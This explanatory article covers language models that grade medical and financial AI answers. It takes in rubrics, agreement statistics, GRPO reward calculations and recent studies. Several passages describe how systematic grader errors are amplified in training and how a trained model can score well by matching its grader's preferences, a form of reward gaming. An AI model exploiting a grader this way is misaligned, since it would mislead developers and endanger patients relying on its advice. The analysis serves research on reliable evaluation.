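# Language models as graders of medical and financial work in AI training

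## What it means for a language model to grade expert work

A grader is a language model that scores the output of another language model. It receives a question, an answer and instructions describing a good answer, and it returns a verdict or a number. Research papers also call it a judge, a verifier or an evaluator. Developers of medical and financial AI use graders to evaluate models and, increasingly, to train them on the scores. They do this because much of the work of doctors and bankers has no answer key, and the people who could mark it are busy and expensive.

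Suppose a parent writes at night that a ten-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.2°C and asks whether to wait until morning. A model replies that fevers are generally harmless, that the baby should drink, and that the parent should call a doctor if things get worse. That advice is reasonable for many older children but dangerous for this baby. According to *Fever*, the American Academy of Pediatrics' advice page for parents, a parent should call the doctor right away if a child under three months has a temperature of 38.0°C or higher. MedlinePlus, a US government health site, gives the same threshold and adds the emergency room as an option. Software that searched the reply for "call a doctor" would find the phrase, but it would not detect the mistake of telling the parent to call only if the baby gets worse.

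Published examples contain similar errors. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reproduces a question about a ten-year-old on antibiotics who had mouth sores, could not eat and felt cold to the touch after taking fever medicine. The reply told the parent "don't worry" twice. The accompanying assessment describes this as a failure to recognize a potential pediatric emergency.

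A comparable task in finance is valuing a company in a spreadsheet. In a discounted cash flow analysis, a banker forecasts the cash a company will generate and reduces the value of cash that arrives later, because money in ten years is worth less than money now. Software can check that the columns add up and that the formulas point to the right cells. It cannot determine whether 4% growth forever is a defensible assumption for this company, or whether a client could follow the reasoning. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., 2026), a set of 100 investment-banking tasks, calls such work "semi-verifiable". The tasks took bankers five hours each on average, and up to 21 hours.

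Experts can mark both kinds of work, but slowly. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had bankers check AI-made deliverables for 24 of these 100 tasks, which was as many as their budget allowed. Two bankers judged each of 2,464 points, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements. One of the language models used as graders in the study judged the same points for about ten dollars in model fees.

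Training makes the gap much wider. If a developer samples eight answers to each of 1,000 medical questions, a doctor who spends five minutes on each answer would need about 670 hours to mark them all. By then, the developer would want to adjust the model and have a new batch marked.

Most graders work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. For the fever question, a pediatrician might give ten points to "tells the parent to contact a doctor now, because of the baby's age" and one point to "mentions fluids". The grader marks each criterion as met or not met. The rubrics in BankerToolBench average 150 criteria per task, weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical). *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall, and an answer that omits an essential item is invalid.

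Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of material, which shifts the internal numbers that determine its output. In a training loop, that material is the model's own answers. The model being trained answers a question, the grader marks the answer, and software turns the verdicts into a single number called the reward, often the share of rubric points earned. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. This general method is called reinforcement learning. It is simplest when a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubric-based rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no such check.

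### Measuring a model and training one

The same grader can do both jobs, but its mistakes have different consequences in each.

Suppose a grader wrongly gives full marks to replies that tell the parent of a feverish newborn to call a doctor "if things get worse", and 3 replies in 100 contain this advice. When a developer uses the grader to measure a finished model, the error makes the model's score slightly too high but doesn't change the model. Someone may draw a wrong conclusion from the score, which can matter a great deal if they are deciding whether to release the model.

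In a training loop, those three replies receive higher rewards than they should, so the algorithm makes replies like them more common. The grader rewards the bad advice again in the next batch, and after enough rounds it may appear in most replies. The error rate the developer measured no longer applies, because it came from answers the model gave before training, which rarely exposed the grader's weak spot.

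A grader's random mistakes do less damage in training than repeatable ones, because they push the model in no consistent direction and mostly slow the learning down. A grader that is wrong 2% of the time in one predictable way could be a worse source of rewards than one that is wrong 6% of the time at random, even though the first is more accurate.

Most of the available evidence concerns measurement rather than training. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that the grader supplied training rewards in only three of 49 studies. In finance, Dücker and colleagues built a grader that matched bankers' verdicts better than most of the alternatives they tried, but they acknowledge that they did not test whether training with it would produce a better model.

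### Ways of specializing a grader

"Medical grader" and "financial grader" can mean several quite different things.

The cheapest approach is to change the instructions and leave the model itself unchanged. A developer tells an ordinary language model to act as an experienced pediatrician, or shows it a few answers that a pediatrician has already marked.

Expert rubrics put more of the expertise in writing. A doctor who writes "under three months, so the parent must call now" into the criteria has already made the difficult judgment, and the grader only has to check the reply against that sentence. This works as long as the rubric's author thought of everything that matters, but a reply can contain a dangerous suggestion that no criterion covers.

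With retrieval, software finds a relevant passage, such as one from a clinical guideline or a drug reference, and gives it to the grader alongside the answer being graded. The grader can then check the answer against the current guideline instead of relying on what it learned in its original training.

Professional tools matter most in finance, where the work to be graded is often a file. Text extracted from a spreadsheet may show a company value of $102 billion without showing whether a formula produced the number or somebody typed it in. Dücker and colleagues' grader opens the workbook itself, runs code on it, and can query market data and company filings. It also receives a written guide to the profession's conventions.

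Of these methods, only fine-tuning on expert scores changes the grader itself. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized open model on answers that physicians had scored, so that its scores would follow the physicians' scoring habits, including ones that nobody had written into a rubric.

Developers often combine these methods, but most of the literature relies on the least expensive ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found prompt engineering, or writing instructions for the model, in nearly all of them. In the smaller review of 49 studies, 43 used graders with no medical specialization. The typical "domain" grader is therefore a general-purpose model given a rubric that an expert wrote. A good result for such a grader may be due more to the rubric than to the model,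 so it is weak evidence of how well the model would grade without the rubric.

### Measuring agreement with experts

Researchers test a grader by having it mark answers that experts have also marked, then comparing the verdicts. The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the percentage of verdicts that match. It is easy to understand but can be badly misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other.

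Suppose an expert considers 50 of 1,000 medical answers dangerous. Grader A passes everything, so it agrees with the expert on the 950 safe answers and its raw agreement is 95%. Grader B flags all 50 dangerous answers but also flags 50 safe ones, so its raw agreement is also 95%. Grader B could be a decent safety filter, but Grader A is useless because it misses every dangerous answer.

Cohen's kappa separates them by subtracting the agreement that would arise by luck:

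kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the expert and the grader would agree if each assigned their usual proportions of passes and flags without looking at the answers. The expert passes 95% of answers and Grader A passes 100%, so by chance they would agree 0.95 × 1 = 95% of the time. Grader A agrees with the expert exactly that often, so its kappa is 0. Grader B passes 90% and flags 10%, which gives a chance agreement of 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. Its kappa is (0.95 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.64. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

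Macro F1 also addresses this problem. The F1 score for flags combines the share of the grader's flags that were right with the share of the expert's flags that the grader found. The score for passes is calculated the same way. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two scores, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one.

Neither number shows which way the errors run. A false pass is a grader's approval of something an expert would reject, and in medicine it is usually the error to worry about. Add a Grader C, which flags 25 of the dangerous answers, misses the other 25 and never flags a safe one:

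| Grader | False passes | Safe answers flagged | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 0.49 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 95% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| C | 25 | 0 | 97.5% | 0.66 | 0.83 |

Grader C does better than Grader B on all three summary statistics but approves half of the dangerous answers. Anyone choosing a grader for safety work also needs the count of false passes.

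The Grader A problem occurs in real data. In the bankers' verdicts that Dücker and colleagues collected, 66.3% of the criteria were met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate but miss every unmet criterion. They therefore report F1 on the "not met" verdicts. Buckley and colleagues saw a similar effect when they left out a step that balanced common and rare scores in their training data. On one task, accuracy hardly changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the grader gave the most common scores more often.

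Kappa also has problems. In a 2012 guide to these statistics, McHugh describes a comparison of human and automated inspection of laboratory samples with 94.2% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.555, and concedes that a laboratory director could not tell from the two figures whether anything is wrong. Kappa is calculated on the assumption that raters guess, which trained experts mostly do not do. McHugh recommends reporting both raw agreement and kappa, and treating a kappa below 0.60 as inadequate in health research.

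It also helps to check what each figure includes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 general-purpose graders and found that on one popular benchmark of chatbot answers, 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance agreement would not normally lower the figure that much, since 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when two verdicts are split evenly. The raw figure leaves out pairs that human raters called a tie, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

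For numerical scores, such as 7 out of 10 for completeness, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. In grading, that is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from disagreement and noise. Its two main versions measure consistency and absolute agreement. If a grader gives every answer exactly two points more than the doctor does, consistency is perfect but absolute agreement is not. The extra two points would do little harm in a ranking of models, but a lot if 7 were the pass mark.

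### Experts as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.64 means little on its own, so researchers usually compare it with expert-to-expert agreement, or how often two qualified people give the same verdict. The reasoning goes back to Jacob Cohen, who devised kappa and pointed out that judgments like these typically have no independent standard of correctness. If two physicians agree on 80% of answers, it makes no sense to demand that a grader agree with either of them on 99%.

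Physician agreement varies a lot between tasks, though. In Buckley and colleagues' data, physicians agreed with one another on 67% of responses to one set of diagnostic cases and 95% of responses to a set of treatment decisions, so "matches physician agreement" is a much weaker claim on the first set than on the second. The standard also depends on who the physicians are. Buckley and colleagues ask whether it should come from average or expert physicians, and from generalists or subspecialists. For the feverish baby, pediatricians and adult-medicine doctors might well set different standards.

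The comparison can also overstate the grader's accuracy relative to the experts'. Researchers often measure experts against each other but measure the grader against a consensus or a corrected label. If two experts each get 5% of yes-or-no verdicts wrong, independently of each other, they will agree about 90.5% of the time. A grader that also gets 5% wrong will agree with the corrected label 95% of the time, so it will appear to outperform the experts even though its error rate is the same.

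Average agreement can also hide weak agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three graders with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but those for individual criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion or fails to refer the user to help, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

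A grader can be consistent without being correct. Norman and colleagues found two graders that gave nearly identical verdicts when the test was repeated but also favoured an answer because of its position in the pair.

Agreement cannot expose a mistake that everyone makes, and this is the hardest limitation to get around. In their review of 49 studies, Li and colleagues warn of "shared ignorance" when the grader and the model it marks come from the same family and learned from the same data, since both will then overlook the same errors. Experts can share blind spots too. If the doctors who set the standard had forgotten the three-month rule, a grader that had also missed it would agree with them on every reply about a feverish newborn.

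## How grades become a training signal

The medical training loops described below all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics problems, to turn grades into changes in the model. GRPO has the model answer a question several times, then makes the answers that were graded well relative to the others more likely and those graded poorly less likely.

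### One training step

Suppose a man writes that he has had pressure in his chest for twenty minutes and his left arm aches. A doctor has written three criteria for grading the reply. The reply should tell him to get emergency care now (10 points), explain that these symptoms can mean a heart attack (5 points), and tell him not to drive himself (3 points).

The trained model writes several replies, which differ because there is an element of chance in how a language model picks its words. Published medical loops use between 6 and 16 replies per question, but four are enough for an example. The grader marks each reply against the rubric, and the formula in *Rubrics as Rewards* turns its verdicts into a weighted sum:

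reward = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

The verdict is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so a reply that earns 13 of the 18 points has a reward of about 0.72. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the reply stands above or below its group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives the standard calculation:

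advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make every word in a reply more probable if the reply's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the adjustment. Most versions limit how much a single update can change the model, and many also penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

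Here are four replies to the man with chest pressure. The last two columns show what happens if the grader mistakenly credits reply B with the emergency advice.

| Reply | Points | Advantage | Points after the mistake | Advantage after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Call an ambulance now. | 10 | +0.41 | 10 | −0.18 |
| B: This could be a heart attack, so don't drive. Get emergency help if it still hurts tomorrow. | 8 | −0.14 | 18 | +1.29 |
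| C: It's probably a pulled muscle, but don't drive. | 3 | −1.51 | 3 | −1.47 |
| D: Call an ambulance now, and don't drive. | 13 | +1.24 | 13 | +0.37 |

With correct grading, the mean is 8.5 points and the standard deviation is about 3.64. The update favours the two replies that send the man to hospital. After one false pass, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is about 5.43, and the reply that tells him to wait until tomorrow has the highest advantage in the group. Reply A's advantage also becomes negative, although the grader marked that reply correctly.

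Comparison within a group makes some grading errors harmless. If the grader gave every reply two extra points, the mean would rise by two and no advantage would change. But the best reply in a bad group still gets a high advantage. If all four replies had left out the emergency advice and earned 8, 5, 3 and 0 points, the first would have an advantage of +1.37. A model that never recommends an ambulance cannot learn to do so from this comparison, because no reply in the group recommends one.

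The advantage usually applies to the whole reply. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives every word of an answer the same advantage. If reply D had also included a wrong aspirin dose, and no criterion covered doses, the update would have made the wrong dose more likely along with the good advice.

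### Four ways to grade an answer

The example uses criterion-by-criterion grading, which a doctor can check. The record would show that the grader credited reply B with emergency advice, and anyone who read the reply could see that this is wrong. But the method requires many verdicts. Ahmadi and colleagues called their grader once per criterion, for six answers to each question, over 1,000 training rounds. At 7.5 criteria per question, the average in the dataset they drew on, that is about 45,000 calls. Each training run took about 26 hours, most of it spent on grading.

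A grader can instead read the whole rubric and give one overall score from 1 to 10. This takes one call per answer, and in *Rubrics as Rewards* it produced slightly better models than the weighted sum. Ahmadi and colleagues also got higher accuracy with the overall score, 41.2% against 39.6% for the weighted sum, though a gap that small on 500 questions could easily be chance. But a score of 7 does not show whether the grader noticed the missing emergency advice.

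In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers and picks the better one. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this only to break ties. When all eight answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. In the paper's training run, this happened in 2.8% of the groups of eight during the first pass through the data and 7.7% during the third, mostly because every answer had full marks. The grader then compared the tied answers in pairs, once in each order, and the software kept a preference only if both orders gave the same winner. Only 120 of 3,388 pairs produced a consistent winner. The grader called most of the others equal, and in 314 pairs its verdict changed when the order was reversed.

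One of the preferences that survived exposed an error in the ordinary grading. The question asked for a radiation dose rate, and the correct answer was 2.14 millirem per hour. Two answers got full marks on all seven criteria, including a criterion that required this figure, but one of them then multiplied the result by 3,600 and concluded that the rate was 7,690. The same model missed this error when it checked the criteria but picked the right answer when it compared the two answers.

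Step-by-step scoring rewards each stage of the reasoning separately, so a model does not get full credit for reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe medical systems that label each step automatically by exploring many continuations from it. A step scores well if these usually end in the right answer. Automatic labelling needs a final answer that software can check, so it suits an exam question better than a message about chest pressure. *Fin-PRM* (2025) applies step-level scoring to financial questions.

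### Who writes the criteria

Physicians seldom write the rubrics in the medical loops. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, researchers at the data company Scale AI had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, working from a reference answer to each one. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, and the rubric makes that smaller figure an essential criterion. If the reference answer is wrong, the grader will penalize every answer that corrects it. Ahmadi and colleagues trained on the heart-related part of the same dataset, so their loop also depends on the reference answers being right.

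To rely less on one model's judgment, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria per question, and a fourth model kept only those that all three had proposed. This removes one model's oddities but not mistakes that all three share. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it can also discard a good criterion that only one model proposed.

Zhu and colleagues also changed how verdicts are scored. Under ordinary scoring, a reply that doesn't mention emergency care and a reply that says it is unnecessary both earn zero on a criterion that calls for it. Their grader instead marks each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), so the second reply scores lower. This seems a clear improvement for medical advice, since denying a danger is a different error from not mentioning it.

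*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) uses the criteria closest to physicians' own. It starts from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria that 262 physicians wrote. Many of these criteria express the same idea about different patients. The researchers, at the health technology group Optum AI, took the part of HealthBench that deals with health data, grouped its criteria by meaning and reduced them to 29 general ones. For each new question, a language model selects the relevant criteria, about 11 or 12 on average, and all criteria carry equal weight.

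General criteria are easy to reuse, but they leave much of the medical judgment to the grader. One of the 29 is that the response "suggests consulting healthcare provider". The reply that told the parent of a feverish ten-week-old to call a doctor if things got worse arguably meets it. Another is that the response conveys high risk and the need for urgent action. A grader could use this one to catch the error, but only if the grader knows that a fever at that age is urgent.

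In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) used published case reports to train models to predict the next step in unusual cases, such as which test to order. The grader, DeepSeek-Chat, compared each answer with what the report described next. It gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of the same four criteria: correctness, grounding in the facts of the case, level of detail and completeness. Correctness had a weight of 3, grounding 2 and the others 1 each, for a maximum of 14 points.

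This standard can count a reasonable answer as wrong, because the doctors in a case report took only one of several reasonable courses. In one case, the trained model recommended an MRI scan for a painless lump near the knee. The doctors had begun with an X-ray and an ultrasound and done the MRI later, so the evaluation counted the recommendation as wrong.

### Results of the medical loops

All five loops raised scores, but the comparisons differ, and so do the graders that produced the final scores.

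| Loop | Test | Comparison score | Score with the method | Grader in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | 1,000 HealthBench questions | 23.9% (trained on overall scores, no rubric) | 35.9% | gpt-4o-mini, also used in training |
| *Health-SCORE* | HealthBench health-data tasks | 32.1% (criteria a model wrote for each question) | 34.5% | GPT-4.1 |
| *ConRub-Med* | HealthBench-Hard, a more difficult subset | 6.3% (before training) | 39.0% | GPT-4.1; Qwen3-32B in training |
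| Ahmadi and colleagues | 500 heart-related HealthBench questions | 36.2% (before training) | 50.2% | GPT-OSS-120B, also used in training |
| *MedUPS* | 500 next-step decisions | 55.2% (before training) | 66.7% | DeepSeek-Chat, also used in training |

Where the same grader supplied the rewards and the final scores, part of the gain may reflect that grader's preferences rather than better medical answers. When Ben Shoham and colleagues had GPT-5.6 regrade the same 500 answers from their best model, the model's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 58.0%. That drop is larger than the model's 5.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 in the original comparison, so the lead may depend on the choice of grader.

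*ConRub-Med* offers better evidence, because a different model graded the final test. The trained model's score on HealthBench-Hard rose about sixfold. On three multiple-choice tests of medical knowledge, its scores rose by only 0.4 to 1.6 points, and on a fourth, PubMedQA, its score fell from 76.4 to 71.8. The training seems to have made the model's answers more complete and careful but added little medical knowledge. That can still be valuable, since a model that can list the signs of a heart attack may still fail to tell a patient to call an ambulance.

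Much of the gain in *Rubrics as Rewards* may come from the reference answers rather than the rubrics. Training on overall scores with no rubric gave 23.9%. Letting the grader see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and turning the reference into a rubric raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference gave 32.0%, about the same as the reference alone. Physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, slightly less than the rubrics a model wrote from references, though this could reflect the grader's preferences as much as the quality of the criteria. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the score. The researchers suggest that models are poor at anticipating the errors that matter, which is a concern if a developer relies on those criteria for safety.

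Ahmadi and colleagues attribute part of their improvement to a bonus for questions with many criteria, although by their own formulas it should have no effect. The bonus multiplies the reward of every answer to a question by the same factor, and GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which has grown by that factor too. In the chest-pressure example, doubling all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged. Their second reward design, which has no bonus, reached 49.8%, almost the same as the 50.2% with it. Both designs did much better than the two methods from *Rubrics as Rewards*, so something in them probably helped, perhaps the different weights or the way they penalize harmful content.

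Training on grades does not always work better than imitation. Ben Shoham and colleagues compared GRPO, which trains on grades, with training the same models to copy the reference answers without a grader. Their largest model scored 66.7% with GRPO and 59.6% with imitation. Their smallest scored 44.4% with GRPO and 50.0% with imitation.

### What the experts checked

None of the five studies compared the training grader's verdicts with clinicians' verdicts on the same criteria, so none gives a false-pass rate for that grader.

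*Rubrics as Rewards* tested whether a rubric helps models tell better answers from worse ones, using 3,027 answers that clinicians had vetted and a worse version of each written by a model. Graders of every size picked the better version more often when they had a rubric. This is useful evidence for rubrics, but telling a good answer from a deliberately damaged one is easier than deciding whether a reply contains adequate emergency advice.

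*Health-SCORE* and *ConRub-Med* had experts check the rubrics rather than the grader's verdicts, so their results don't show whether the grader applied the rubrics correctly. For *Health-SCORE*, two experts checked whether each specific criterion belonged under its general one in 500 groupings, and agreed 95% of the time. For *ConRub-Med*, two medical experts reviewed the criteria for 17 questions and rated 99.3% of them clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. For *MedUPS*, the researchers reviewed 30 verdicts after each revision of the grader's instructions, but no clinician took part.

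In a study by Ahmadi and colleagues, a practicing clinician who was also a co-author reviewed 56 of the trained model's answers, finding 34 acceptable and labelling one "unsafe". The study's abstract reports the one unsafe answer, but the clinician also judged that eight answers could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further medical input. Five answers missed an emergency referral, and four gave false reassurance. A heavily weighted emergency criterion should discourage these errors. The clinician did not review the grader's verdicts, so the review cannot show whether the grader also missed the errors or the rubrics failed to cover them.

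Several of these projects involved companies, such as Ant Group in *ConRub-Med*, but the papers describe research models rather than products. Zhu and colleagues state that clinical use would require independent validation.

### Checkable answers in finance

Published training loops in finance more often avoid the problem by using questions with known answers. Pan and colleagues describe the reward for Fin-o1, a financial reasoning model, as a set of rules covering accuracy, format and logical consistency, with a bonus for long reasoning only if the answer is correct. *FinWorld* (2025), a platform for building financial AI, combines a reward for the correct answer with one for the required format.

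*Fin-R1* (2025) uses a language model as a grader, but for a much narrower task. Qwen2.5-Max compares the trained model's answer with the known solution and returns 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. It has to recognize that "$1.2 billion" and "1,200 million dollars" are the same amount, but it needs far less expertise than a grader of medical advice because it doesn't have to determine whether the amount is right.

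Other training loops base their rewards on market outcomes. Trading-R1, which Pan and colleagues also describe, learns to choose between five recommendations from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Its training labels are based on later price movements, adjusted for volatility. *Alpha-R1* (2025) trains a model to select factors, which are signals that may predict returns, and uses the resulting portfolio's return as the reward. A persuasive but empty explanation cannot raise that return, but luck can, so *Alpha-R1* describes financial rewards as "verifiable yet noisy". For example, a careful analysis may lose money in a month when a reckless one is profitable. A model trained mainly on a rising market could also learn to recommend buying regardless of the evidence.

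These rewards cover only part of what finance professionals do and leave out the judgment calls in a valuation, such as the choice of growth rate. To train a model on those calls, a developer would still need a banker's judgment or a grader that could reproduce it.

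## How closely general-purpose graders match clinicians

Without such comparisons from the training loops, the evidence for trusting medical graders comes from studies of finished answers. The largest of these studies came with HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Its original grader was GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, and OpenAI compared the model's grades with a separate set of physicians' verdicts.

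### The HealthBench check

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) describe this set in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Each example pairs a model's reply with one of 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. One criterion, for instance, covers emergency referrals. Of HealthBench's 262 physicians, 186 judged whether the replies met the criteria. They gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 examples, usually two per example.

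One example might be the reply telling the parent of a feverish ten-week-old to call a doctor if things get worse, with a criterion that asks for an urgent referral. One physician marks the criterion as not met, while a more lenient colleague marks it as met. The check compares the grader with each physician separately, so the grader gets one match and one mismatch whatever it answers. The check also compares each physician separately with the colleagues who marked the same example, so neither the grader nor the physicians have the advantage of being compared with a consensus.

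GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. Results varied by theme. In their review of 49 studies, Li and colleagues give ranges of 0.57 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1 and 0.57 to 0.73 for physicians.

Other researchers have repeated the check with similar results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 on a sample of 3,000 examples. *MeditronFO* (2026) used the full set and got 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller model, against 0.672 for the physicians. The least favourable result comes from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. On 52 conversations that overlapped with OpenAI's set, its graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728. That sample is small, but it shows that whether a grader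 matches physicians can depend on which conversations are tested.

Two graders can also agree with physicians about equally often and still give different scores. When *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade the open model gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 6.4 points lower on the 34 shared criteria than OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1 as the grader. On the full benchmark, however, Gemma gave higher scores than GPT-4.1. The paper concludes that no single correction could convert one grader's scores into the other's.

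*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found large differences between graders on a harder comparison. Its researchers took HealthBench answers from OpenAI's o3, had another model insert errors, and scored the pairs of original and altered answers with three strong graders from different model families. All three graders gave the same result (win, loss or tie) on only 37.7% of pairs. Ties were the most common result for every grader, and one changed verdict is enough to break a tie, so this measure probably exaggerates how much the graders disagreed on individual criteria.

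In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks based on real conversations between clinicians and AI. *When Rubrics Fail* lists GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting as the benchmark's recommended grader. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested. OpenAI says it beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The 0.709 figure does not apply to this benchmark, because both the grader and the tasks are different. A model that grades its own answers also needs a check for self-preference.

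### Why the physician standard is low

Matching physicians on HealthBench is a modest achievement because the physicians often disagreed with each other, splitting on 22.5% of the examples. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, the published totals imply a kappa of about 0.36 between them, well below McHugh's threshold of 0.60.

The Japanese physicians in *JHealthBench-L* had almost the same raw agreement, 75.6%, but a kappa of 0.51, because their verdicts were more evenly divided between met and not met. When two of them graded the same answer, their total scores, which would be the reward in a training loop, still differed by an average of 0.235, where full marks are 1.

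Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's score mostly reflects this disagreement, which limits how well any grader can do. But the limit is well above GPT-4.1's 0.71. A grader that matched the physicians whenever they agreed would have a macro F1 of roughly 0.80 to 0.86, depending on how it graded the other examples. If GPT-4.1 answered "met" about as often as the physicians did, its score implies that it contradicted both of them on about one in eight of the examples where they agreed. A third physician would no doubt disagree with the first two on some of those examples as well, but these are the cases most likely to be real grading errors, and a single F1 score doesn't separate such errors from differences of opinion.

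Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the sources of the disagreement, first by splitting the variation in verdicts into parts. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%, so few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, because some are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% came from particular combinations of reply, criterion and physician, or from chance.

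The choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. No medical specialty differed reliably from any other, and the length and wording of the text did little to predict disagreement. These results suggest that recruiting different doctors or rewriting the rubric may not help much.

Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed on borderline ones. Part of this pattern is circular, since the researchers measured a reply's quality by how many physicians passed it. When they left out the example's own votes, they still found an effect, but it explained only about 3% of the variation. The pattern could be a problem for training with GRPO, which compares several replies from the same model, because the differences between those replies may be the kind that physicians disagree about.

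The other factor was missing information. If the parent had written only "my baby has a fever", without giving an age, a doctor who pictured a two-year-old might accept advice to wait, while one who pictured a newborn would not. Physicians split on 28.0% of examples with gaps or ambiguous phrasing like this, compared with 13.2% of examples with no uncertainty, so the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high (odds ratio 2.55). Where the uncertainty lay in medicine itself, they split on 13.4% of examples, about as often as with no uncertainty (odds ratio 1.01), perhaps because doctors find it easy to agree that a reply should admit what nobody knows.

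A developer could therefore reduce some disagreement by adding the missing information to the questions before using them for training or testing. The gain would be limited, since missing information explained only 3.4% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians judging the same case differently on different occasions. No HealthBench physician marked the same example twice, so the data can't show this, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal cells gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

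### Tasks that need more judgment

Agreement tends to fall as tasks require more judgment from the grader. In their review of 49 studies, Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for partly structured tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The trend is plausible, but the figures are not all on the same scale, since the 0.47 is an intraclass correlation and the 0.71 appears to be HealthBench's macro F1.

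The lower figure comes from MedHELM, a broad benchmark of medical tasks. Its researchers compared clinicians from 14 specialties, who rated answers on a numerical scale, with a jury, meaning several graders whose scores are combined. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the jury's small lead reflects steadier scoring rather than better judgment, which seems right, since averaging removes some of the noise that remains in an individual clinician's score.

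*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) tested a jury of three language models, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on 300 cases from South African public hospitals. Panels of two internists or two pediatricians agreed on a diagnosis for each case. They then scored 330 other diagnoses, most of them from AI models, on a scale of 1 to 5 for accuracy, alternatives considered, reasoning and safety. The jury models scored nearly all of the same diagnoses, using the panel's diagnosis as a reference, and the researchers averaged the three models' scores.

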